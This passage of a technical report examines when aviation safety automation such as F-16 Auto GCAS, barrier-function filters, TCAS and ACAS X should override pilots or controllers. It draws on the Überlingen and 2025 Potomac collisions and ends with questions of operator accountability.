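In the combined test, the aircraft was caught between traffic on its right and terrain, and it turned left and climbed. That manoeuvre satisfied both functions, so the test showed that they can work together but not which takes priority when they conflict. The system located the other aircraft from its broadcast position and would have missed one without broadcast equipment. Shield AI planned to address that limitation next and to offer the software to customers by mid-2026. Logan, an engineering director at the company, doesn't mention any failures or say how many runs were made.

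### The F-16's last-second recovery

The best-tested design of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor understood the danger but could not control the student's aircraft, much like a controller watching an unmanned one.

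Hobbs and colleagues give the system's three main design rules in order of precedence.

| Rule | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting system has failed; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
| Do not interfere | No recovery during landing; the pilot can turn the system off and choose the level of protection |
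| Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted escape path would touch the terrain plus a buffer; stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it |

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pulled up during a landing, or rolled the aircraft upside down in response to a faulty sensor, could itself cause a crash. Pilots would also switch such a system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to make pilots do this.

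To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and recover when they felt they must. From these results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. The system counts the time left until a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and an activation with less than 1.5 seconds left doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the student's dive, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so it fell about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

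The pilot can choose a normal setting or, for low flying, one with smaller buffers and less protection. The pilot can also start a recovery manually. Skoog told Aviation Week that the system briefly locks the pilot out, which seems to contradict the rule that the pilot can interrupt it. Both can be true if ordinary stick movements have no effect during a recovery but a deliberate interrupt stops it. An unconscious pilot who slumps onto the stick would then not cancel the manoeuvre.

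According to Air Combat Command, testing that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were representative of service, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, one more of each than Aviation Week reported in 2021. The laboratory gives no date for its count, so the count may omit recent cases. The laboratory also attributes three-quarters of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents.

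### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function makes the change gradual. It is a number that measures the safety margin, positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. In its simplest form, the rule is:

rate of change of the margin ≥ −α × margin.

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second. It may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, 50 at 500 feet, and 10 at 100 feet. If the pilot asks for a descent of 40 feet per second, the filter doesn't intervene until the aircraft is 400 feet above the minimum. Below that, the filter reduces the descent to the fastest rate still allowed, but this limit doesn't apply to climbs.

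A pilot cannot set the rate of descent directly, though. Pulling the stick changes the aircraft's pitch, which takes time to change its vertical speed. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, therefore use a rule that includes acceleration:

vertical acceleration + k₂ × climb rate + k₁ × height above the buffer ≥ 0.

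If k₂ is 1 and k₁ is 0.25, for example, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second may accelerate downwards at up to 50 metres per second squared when it is 600 metres above the buffer, so the rule hardly restricts the pilot. At 400 metres, the aircraft may not descend any faster. If it were still descending at 100 metres per second at 300 metres, it would have to accelerate upwards at 25 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Of the pitch commands that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to the pilot's.

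The rule is useful only if the aircraft can do what it requires. If it requires 15 g and the aircraft can manage only 9 g, the inequality has no solution. As with a switch, the designer still has to work out where recovery is possible.

### The F-16 tests at Edwards

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual filter on the VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to try out new control software. Their filter, called Guardrails, draws on the theory of control barrier functions but avoids solving the inequality, which would require too much computation for a model of an aircraft. Instead, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and measures how much margin would remain. It then mixes the two commands:

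command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 at the boundary. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees per second towards a geofence, and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft rolls towards the geofence at 10 degrees per second. When λ is 0.75, the commands cancel out. When λ is 1, the aircraft follows only the backup command.

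In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, deliberately trying to break the aircraft's limits. The limits included a geofence, an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence, even in a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. The pilot regained control whenever he flew away from a limit.

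The load briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The filter had limited the command, but the aircraft overshot it because its actuators are more complicated than the filter's model of them. The overshoot was harmless at 4 g in a fighter, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so a real aircraft needs an extra margin.

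When the pilot kept pushing down at the minimum altitude, the aircraft bobbed slightly because λ rose as the aircraft approached the limit and fell as it moved away. A stronger filter would have reduced the motion, but Singletary and colleagues preferred to leave the pilot more authority. They also found that the filter began to act earlier than necessary near the minimum altitude.

Guardrails combines several limits by using whichever margin is smallest, without ranking them. This approach worked because a level turn respects the geofence and both altitude limits. In the valley example, no manoeuvre satisfies all three functions, so the aircraft would still need a ranking to decide which limit to break.

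### A pilot who keeps commanding a dive

Altunkaya and Özkol also tested their filter on an F-16, but only in simulation. In one scenario, the aircraft dived from 3,500 metres while a conscious pilot continued to command a dive and a roll. The filter levelled the wings and pulled up, and a second filter kept the load and the wing's angle to the airflow within limits. The aircraft stayed above the 100-metre buffer over the ground. But the pilot kept pushing, and the filter's pitch command began to switch rapidly. The pilot regained authority once the danger had passed.

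Altunkaya and Özkol also started 850 dives from random conditions over flat ground, and the filter prevented a crash in 849. In the one failure, the aircraft began at 1,121 metres, flying at 330 metres per second and banked 97 degrees, with its nose about 65 degrees down. It was losing roughly 300 metres of height every second and would have hit the ground in less than four seconds on the same path. A pull-up at 9 g did not save it. Recovery may already have been impossible when the run began.

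The results are less informative about mountains or damaged aircraft, because the random dives used no terrain and the filter relies on an accurate aerodynamic model. The study also lists the pilot's ability to intervene among its requirements, yet in the test with the conscious pilot the filter never lets the pilot fly below the buffer. A pilot trying to land in a field after an engine failure would need that protection switched off.

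### With and without an override

A pilot who can override the safety function can prevent a crash when the function is wrong, but can also cause one by canceling a correct recovery. Whether the override makes the aircraft safer depends largely on how often the function activates without a real danger.

Suppose a system activates 1,000 times, and 10 of these activations are false. Suppose also that a false activation causes an accident one time in ten if nobody stops it, and that pilots with an override stop nine out of ten false activations.

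| | No override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents from false activations | 1 | 0.1 |
| Accidents from cancelled correct recoveries | 0 | 990 × the share that pilots wrongly cancel |

The override is worth having only if pilots wrongly cancel fewer than about 1 in 1,100 correct recoveries. If half of the activations were false, the limit would rise to about 1 in 11. A very reliable function therefore weakens the case for an override, at least on these numbers.

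The comparison changes if pilots distrust a system they cannot interrupt and turn it off before the flight. If they do this 1 per cent of the time, about 10 of the 990 real emergencies have no protection, whereas false activations would cause one accident. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. An override can therefore save more lives by keeping the system switched on than are lost through wrong cancellations.

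The pilot must also think to use an override. The Boeing 737 MAX had switches that could stop MCAS from moving the tail. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 never used them before the crash, although another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely.

A remote pilot has much less use for an override during a last-second recovery. Auto GCAS acts with 1.5 seconds or less to spare, much less time than the remote pilots in NASA's simulations needed to respond to a red warning. The remote pilot therefore has to exercise authority over such a function beforehand, for example by choosing smaller buffers or switching off ground avoidance for a landing. When the link is lost, the aircraft has to use the settings already on board. It also has to check late commands, since a descent ordered just before the recovery could arrive just after it and restart the dive.

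### When the pilot misjudges who has control

Pilots can also fail to override a function because they don't know it has taken control, or misunderstand what it is doing. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) examined this in *Petri Net-Based Modelling of Human-Automation Conflicts in Aviation*, focusing on autopilots that change mode without making it obvious, so that the aircraft doesn't behave as the pilot expects.

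The researchers represented the pilot and the autopilot in a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from state to state as events occur. A conflict appears as a deadlock, where the tokens can no longer move because the two sides' states are incompatible. They found three conflicts in an autopilot they had designed, then tested ten general aviation pilots on them in a flight simulator. Eight pilots failed to notice one of the conflicts, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the other two, but three handled one of these incorrectly, and only one claimed to understand what the autopilot had done in the other.

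With only ten pilots, the experiment cannot estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that a designer can find some of these conflicts through analysis before a pilot encounters them.

A conflict can be hard to resolve even when the machine displays the reason for its action. In *Cognitive Conflict in Human-Automation Interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) had volunteers steer a ground robot and identify a target. During the task, the robot's battery ran low and it automatically started back to base. Most volunteers kept trying to examine the target, concentrating on it so closely that they missed or misunderstood the battery warning.

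Auto GCAS partly addresses this problem by signaling to the pilot when a recovery begins and ends. A gradual filter has no clear start or end, because at a λ of 0.4 the pilot and the backup are both flying the aircraft. This shared control would be especially hard for a remote pilot to recognize, because they cannot feel how the aircraft responds. If the remote pilot reacts to a weak response by commanding a steeper turn, the aircraft may turn much more sharply than intended when the filter releases control. The display therefore needs to show the pilot's command next to the one the aircraft is following, and which limit accounts for the difference.

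## When collision avoidance contradicts the controller

A collision-avoidance function can order a climb while the controller is ordering a descent. The crew hears both orders, but the controller may not know about the order to climb. In 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed the collision-avoidance function, killing 71 people. Pilots must now follow the function's order when it conflicts with the controller's. On an unmanned aircraft, a designer can build that rule into the software.

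### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and reads the altitude from the reply. If the time to closest approach gets too short, the system first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre on this alert alone, according to Wagner (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory. At normal cruising altitudes, the thresholds for the two alerts are 48 and 35 seconds before closest approach.

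TCAS II chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both flight paths and comparing the resulting gaps in height. It assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. Where possible, it avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude, so the lower aircraft usually descends.

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the unit that first chooses a direction, up or down, sends its choice to the other, which must take the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address changes its choice. The pilots take no part in this exchange. As the encounter develops, TCAS II can raise the required climb or descent rate to 2,500 feet per minute, relax the order or reverse it.

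### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The table follows the reconstruction in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal accident investigators.

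| Time before collision | Controller | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 s | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 s | Finishes the instruction | TCAS orders a descent; the captain begins it 2 seconds later | TCAS orders a climb; the pilot begins to descend |
| 29 s | Repeats the instruction | | |
| 22 s | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
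| 13 s | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | |
| 8 s | | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 s | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS instructed it to descend. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He followed the instruction but could not report it at once because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

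The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and had seen its lights. When the controller told them to descend, the instructor in command told the pilot flying to do so. TCAS issued a command to climb as the descent was beginning. A copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the nose down again.

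The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller rather than TCAS, but it offers three possible reasons, alone or in combination. He may have had great confidence in air traffic control, doubted that TCAS entitled him to deviate from a clearance, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew had been taught TCAS theory but had not practised in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had practised in a simulator, but never with an advisory that contradicted a controller.

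The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and a telephone fault had kept him busy with a delayed Airbus. He would have had to order the Tupolev's descent a minute earlier to preserve the required separation. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus, so he did not hear the Boeing crew's report. His radar image did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision.

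He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the sky. Seeing the Boeing might not have helped, because the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second and a pilot can hardly judge distance or relative height at night.

TCAS II could reverse an order only if certain conditions were met, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together and never met those conditions. A later version, TCAS II 7.1, can detect this kind of parallel descent and reverse one aircraft's order.

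### Why both crews need the same rule

Either set of orders would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The table gives rough height differences at the crossing point, calculated from the recorded descents and the response that TCAS assumes.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing keeps to its clearance and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | 1,400 feet | 750 feet |
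| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | 1,100 feet |

The crews therefore needed to follow the same rule, whether it favoured TCAS or the controller. The argument for TCAS is that it updates every second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller was speaking to only one crew and had a radar image that updated every 12 seconds. A controller has a better view of the surrounding traffic, but in the last half-minute before a possible collision, avoiding the other aircraft matters more.

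In 2002 the documents did not give crews a clear rule for when TCAS and the controller disagreed. ICAO's technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but its flight procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. A leaflet from European regulators told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

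ICAO gave resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japan had asked for this change after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. Pilots must now follow an advisory even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, puts advisories above everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

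### When the controller's responsibility stops and resumes

ICAO's procedures already covered the controller's side in 2002. When an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller stops being responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. When the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path, but should still pass on information about other traffic. Responsibility resumes in one of two ways:

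- the crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance, and the controller acknowledges this;
- the crew reports that it is returning to the clearance, the controller issues a different one, and the crew acknowledges it.

A controller's responsibility for separation can therefore end before the controller knows it. At Überlingen, the Boeing began its descent about 34 seconds before the collision, but its crew reported the manoeuvre only 13 seconds before. For the 21 seconds in between, the controller was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft but had no reason to stop giving instructions. An immediate report from the Boeing would have barred him only from redirecting the Boeing, and the critical instruction went to the Tupolev, whose crew never reported its own advisory. ICAO has since changed its rules so that the controller's responsibility also ends when a pilot reports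 an advisory, even if the aircraft has not yet left its clearance, but this doesn't help when the report is late.

If an unmanned aircraft follows an advisory after losing its link, the controller's responsibility lapses as usual. It is harder to tell when that responsibility resumes, because there is no crew on board to report that the aircraft is back on its clearance. The remote pilot could telephone, as in the simulated flight near Rotterdam, but might not know what the aircraft has done. The operator and air traffic control therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as a return to the clearance, such as the aircraft holding its last assigned altitude.

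### Whether pilots follow the advisory

Changing the rule did not ensure that pilots would comply. In a study published in 2007, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared advisories with radar tracks around Boston. Only 13 per cent of responses were as quick and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. In 63 per cent, pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24 per cent they went the opposite way. Some of the pilots who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary, so these responses were not necessarily all dangerous. The results are also old and come from only one area.

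A conscientious crew can be slower than the system is designed for. The BFU judged the Boeing captain's reaction to be correct, but the aircraft took about 14 seconds from the order to reach 1,500 feet per minute. It would have taken about 8 seconds with a five-second response and the standard quarter-g acceleration.

A controller's instruction again contradicted a TCAS advisory over Switzerland in 2011. TCAS ordered an Airbus to descend and a Raytheon business jet to climb, but the controller, who could not see either order, told the business jet to descend immediately. Its crew complied, and the two aircraft passed less than a nautical mile apart at almost the same height. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced, and the precedence rule had been in force for years.

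One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the advisory. In 2002, pilots had to switch the autopilot off and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that follows the advisory while the pilots monitor it and can take over. This removes the delay in the pilots' response and makes it less likely that a crew under pressure will manoeuvre the wrong way. It does not protect against an advisory based on a false altitude, so the crew still needs a way to stop the manoeuvre.

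### Showing the advisory to the controller

TCAS can also send its advisories to the ground. The equipment for this existed in 2002, but air traffic control had not activated it. Some air traffic services have since put advisories on controllers' screens.

In the Überlingen collision, the controller's radar image updated every 12 seconds. It changed 20 and 8 seconds before the collision, so the previous update would have come 32 seconds before it, 4 seconds after TCAS issued its advisories. If the controller's display had shown the advisories at that update, he would have had about 3 seconds to notice them before he repeated his instruction. With less favourable timing, they could have appeared 12 seconds after TCAS issued them.

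A display would also leave the controller unsure whether the crew was complying. Here it would have shown "climb" next to a descending aircraft. The controller might then have tried to correct the crew, giving another instruction to people who already had conflicting ones, or stayed silent and let the descent continue. Telling the crew to follow TCAS would have been best in this case, but in another encounter the crew might be departing from the advisory to avoid the ground. The strongest argument for the display is that it can stop a controller from contradicting the advisory. To do so, it needs to show the advisory within a second or two, and procedures need to specify whether a displayed advisory ends the controller's responsibility as a pilot's report does.

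### What ACAS X changes for unmanned aircraft

ACAS X is the family of systems intended to succeed TCAS II. Its engineers use a Markov decision process, the type of model used for the waiting-time map, to calculate the expected penalty for each possible order in advance. The model assigns a very high penalty to a near-collision and a lower one to an unnecessary alert or a reversal. In flight, the system looks up the present situation and selects the order with the lowest expected penalty. It allows for uncertainty about where both aircraft will go, including how the pilot will respond. It uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast as well as transponder replies.

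ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, can turn to avoid a light aircraft whose altitude is unknown, but a climb or descent is easier to coordinate with an airliner that carries TCAS II. NASA flew an early version of ACAS Xu on its Ikhana unmanned aircraft in 2014. RTCA, the US body that develops avionics standards, published the standard for ACAS Xu in 2020 and one for ACAS sXu, a small-drone version, in 2022.

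The remote pilot may be the slowest part of an unmanned aircraft system. The table shows how much height an aircraft can gain or lose before the closest approach, assuming the standard acceleration and a vertical rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The remote pilot's time adds half a second of satellite delay to the 10-second response to a red warning in NASA's simulations.

| Warning time | Automatic response after 1 s | Pilot on board after 5 s | Remote pilot after 10.5 s |
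|---|---|---|---|
| 35 s | 810 feet | 710 feet | 570 feet |
| 25 s | 560 feet | 460 feet | 320 feet |
| 15 s | 310 feet | 210 feet | 70 feet |

TCAS II uses its 35-second threshold at high altitude and its 15-second threshold near the ground. The remote pilot's delay uses up some of this margin at high altitude and most of it near the ground. The remote pilots in NASA's simulations were choosing their own manoeuvre, so they might respond faster to a simple order to climb. Even so, the table supports an automatic response at low altitude while the link is working.

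A designer could give the pilot a few seconds to object before the aircraft acts. Acting after five seconds instead of one reduces the available height by 100 feet, which is acceptable with a 35-second warning but is a third of the available height with a 15-second warning. When the link is lost, the pilot cannot object, so there is no reason to wait.

Late commands are also dangerous here. If a controller ordered a descent just before ACAS Xu started a climb, and the aircraft then accepted the order, it would repeat the Tupolev's error. The software can reject any command opposite to a current advisory, which enforces the precedence rule without relying on anyone's judgement under pressure. However, this also prevents a pilot who knows the advisory is wrong from correcting it. A separate, deliberate cancel command would let the pilot do so, though at low altitude it would often arrive too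 late.

### The Washington collision of 2025

Giving collision avoidance precedence does not help if the system issues no order. On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart had passed to the helicopter's crew.

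The controller told the crew about the jet when it was about 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor pilot said the crew had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft keeps clear of it by eye. The controller agreed. Bramble (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA sets no minimum distance for visual separation.

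The NTSB found that the instructor had not positively identified the jet among the lights of several aircraft. Poor radio reception had also kept the crew from hearing that the jet was circling to a different runway. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller again asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds during the call, blocking the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported the jet in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

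The controller had given the task to a crew that lacked the awareness to perform it, and the crew's confident replies hid this. According to AIN (2026), the probable cause included the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings.

The jet's TCAS II gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, which would have told them to climb or descend. Wagner explains that TCAS II withholds all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Its designers set these limits mainly to reduce nuisance alerts. The jet's crew did not detect the helicopter until about a second before impact. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. Its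 crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these low-level routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

Investigators simulated the encounter with newer equipment.

| Change | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in the jet | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
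| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 90 per cent lower |
| ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, in the helicopter | Risk of a near-collision more than 50 per cent lower |

ACAS Xa currently has the same altitude limits as TCAS II. Installing it without changing those limits would have given the jet's crew more time to look for the other aircraft, but still no order to maneuver. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level, just below even the reduced limit, so the benefit in the simulations must have come from orders issued earlier in the approach.

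The NTSB report makes a strong case for lower limits, but the simulations Wagner describes concern only this accident. A regulator also has to consider how many unnecessary climbs the change would cause at busy airports, including those due to spurious alerts. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that the board recommended ACAS X for both new and existing aircraft. Airlines will need years to do this, and meanwhile an unmanned aircraft near an airport will meet airliners that get no collision-avoidance orders at low altitude.

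### Drones that have to avoid traffic alone

Small drones usually fly below 400 feet, where TCAS II would never issue an order. They need a system with different limits, often one that acts without a remote pilot. Callari and colleagues tested two ways for Amazon's delivery drone to choose an escape manoeuvre in 10,000 simulated encounters with helicopters, aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. The drone could move up to 30 metres from its route in any direction. It flew one manoeuvre without correcting it on the way, and began returning to its route after 20 seconds.

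The simpler method steers directly away from the point where the drone expects the other aircraft to pass. The alternative steers at right angles to the plane defined by the two flight paths, because errors in distance spread the other aircraft's possible positions mostly across that plane. Cameras measure an aircraft's distance much less accurately than its direction.

| | No manoeuvre | Away from the expected position | Away from the plane |
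|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 980 | 81 | 34 |
| Collisions that the manoeuvre itself caused | – | 48 | 9 |
| Collisions excluding balloons | 414 | 80 | 33 |

Steering away from the plane cut collisions by 97 per cent overall, but more than half of the original collisions were with balloons, which are easy to avoid. Without balloons, the reduction was 92 per cent. Callari and colleagues also found that the ranking of the methods depends on the space available. When the drone could move only 15 metres up or down, 12.7 per cent of the collisions remained with steering away from the plane, compared with 8.8 per cent with the simpler method, because steering away from the plane relies mostly on vertical moves. A drone under a low ceiling may therefore need a different rule from one in open air.

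In these simulations, the other aircraft never reacts to the drone. A real pilot who saw the drone might dodge in the same direction. The two aircraft would not be coordinating, and the drone could not change its fixed manoeuvre in response.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) takes the opposite approach for an aircraft that can't easily manoeuvre, such as one gliding to an emergency landing. Software plans that aircraft's route and sends advisories to the aircraft around it. In simulations of more than 900 forced landings in recorded Washington traffic, the software found a workable advisory for all 575 conflicts. Each advisory took at most 5.7 seconds, including a one-second data-link delay but not the pilot's response time. The surrounding aircraft have to cooperate, and their crews could receive an advisory that conflicts with an instruction from a controller or TCAS.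 ICAO's precedence rule covers collision-avoidance systems on board, so a service like this would need its own place in the order of precedence before crews could rely on it.

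## Who answers for the action

Under US flight rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the rules as far as necessary, but must explain the decision if the FAA asks. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues from a committee of the standards body ASTM, points out that only the pilot in command has this emergency power. The company that operates the aircraft writes the procedures and employs the pilot, but it cannot set the rules aside during a flight.

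The rule gives one person authority, responsibility and accountability, which works as long as that person can control what the aircraft does. The NASA memorandum *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four degrees of control.

| Person's position | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Has to act, with help from the machine | Navigation equipment that helps the pilot find a heading |
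| On the loop | Monitors, and can take full control at any time | Autopilot |
| Over the loop | Gives guidance, but cannot take full control | Global Hawk, a military drone whose remote pilot can send new waypoints but cannot move the control surfaces directly |
| Out of the loop | Can only start or stop the function | Engine computer with no manual override |

A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, so it is reasonable to hold the pilot responsible for the result. But if an unmanned aircraft starts an escape with 23 seconds to go, the remote pilot has no time to assess it. The aircraft may also have taken authority without the pilot's consent, as Tabassum and Bai's allocation agent does. The pilot-in-command rule would still make the pilot directly responsible for a manoeuvre they did not choose and could not stop.

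Engine computers show that the rule is compatible with some automation of this kind. Pilots have flown for decades with engines they cannot control by hand, and if the software fails, investigators look to the manufacturer. But unlike fuel control, an escape manoeuvre may involve a choice between risks to different people, because it can endanger people on the ground or in a third aircraft.

The rule is also hard to apply to a pilot with many aircraft. A pilot who divides an hour equally among twenty aircraft can give each three minutes, but would be directly responsible for all twenty the whole time. If a team of pilots shares the aircraft, investigators also need a record of who commanded each one at any given moment. Blanks and colleagues list command of several flights at once among the questions regulators still have to answer.

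### The machine acts, but a person is responsible

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, uses the term authority–responsibility mismatch for cases where one agent may perform an action but another is responsible for its outcome. One example is electric air taxis, which can be hard to control when they change from flying on their wings to hovering. Designers have therefore proposed an automatic hover mode, which might engage by itself below a certain speed or slow the aircraft so that it stops at a chosen point. In some of these designs, the automation takes over the hovering, but the pilot may have the new task of monitoring it, checking the displays frequently to know what the aircraft is doing and being ready to intervene.

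Bhattacharyya found that people are bad at such monitoring. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report that gave the Fitts list its name describes people as poor *passive* monitors, rather than poor monitors in general. A designer may therefore be able to keep a remote pilot attentive by giving the pilot regular decisions, such as choosing between two routes. This could help the pilot notice a conflict early, but it can't give the pilot more time to respond when only a few seconds remain.

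The mismatch can also be hidden in the safety analysis. US certification rules for airliners require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. For each possible failure, analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond. Neogi and colleagues note that both requirements assume a pilot who uses the aircraft as a tool. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two industry committees to examine how such analyses treat the crew, but the industry still has no established best practice for checking assumptions about how the crew will respond. If an analysis relies on a remote pilot to correct a fault within 10 seconds but the pilot needs 25, it gives the pilot a responsibility that the pilot cannot fulfil.

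A designer can remove the mismatch between the machine's authority and the person's responsibility by returning authority to the person, but there isn't time for this in the last seconds before a possible collision. The designer can instead make the machine responsible for the task as well, so that no pilot has to watch it continuously. Someone must still answer for the result, because software cannot.

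### Operational control by an organisation

The operator is the obvious candidate to answer for the action. This is the person or organisation with "operational control", which US law defines as authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. An airline exercises this control mainly through procedures that its director of operations and chief pilot approve and its dispatchers and pilots apply to each flight.

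Blanks and colleagues argue that an operator can delegate authority and responsibility to automation in the same way, through procedures the regulator approves. The operator would remain accountable because it buys, configures and maintains the system. They compare this with maintenance, where an airline can pay another company to overhaul an engine but must still answer for whether the work was done properly.

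This arrangement is fair only if the operator has some control over the software. Blanks and colleagues therefore want the operator to be able to see how the automation makes decisions and configure it to follow the operator's procedures. The manufacturer would have to state the limits of what the automation can do. Without these measures, the operator would be answerable for actions it could not influence, much like the remote pilot in the last seconds.

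Emergencies are a harder case because the power to break the rules belongs to the pilot in command, not to the organisation. If an unmanned aircraft has lost its link and can avoid a light aircraft only by entering closed airspace, no pilot can make that decision during the flight. Blanks and colleagues suggest that the operator could define such exceptions beforehand and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The aircraft would then be following an approved procedure instead of deciding to break a rule. But this covers only emergencies that somebody has foreseen, and Blanks and colleagues leave open whether software should ever have the power to break a rule on its own judgement.

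### NASA's scheme for automated self-separation

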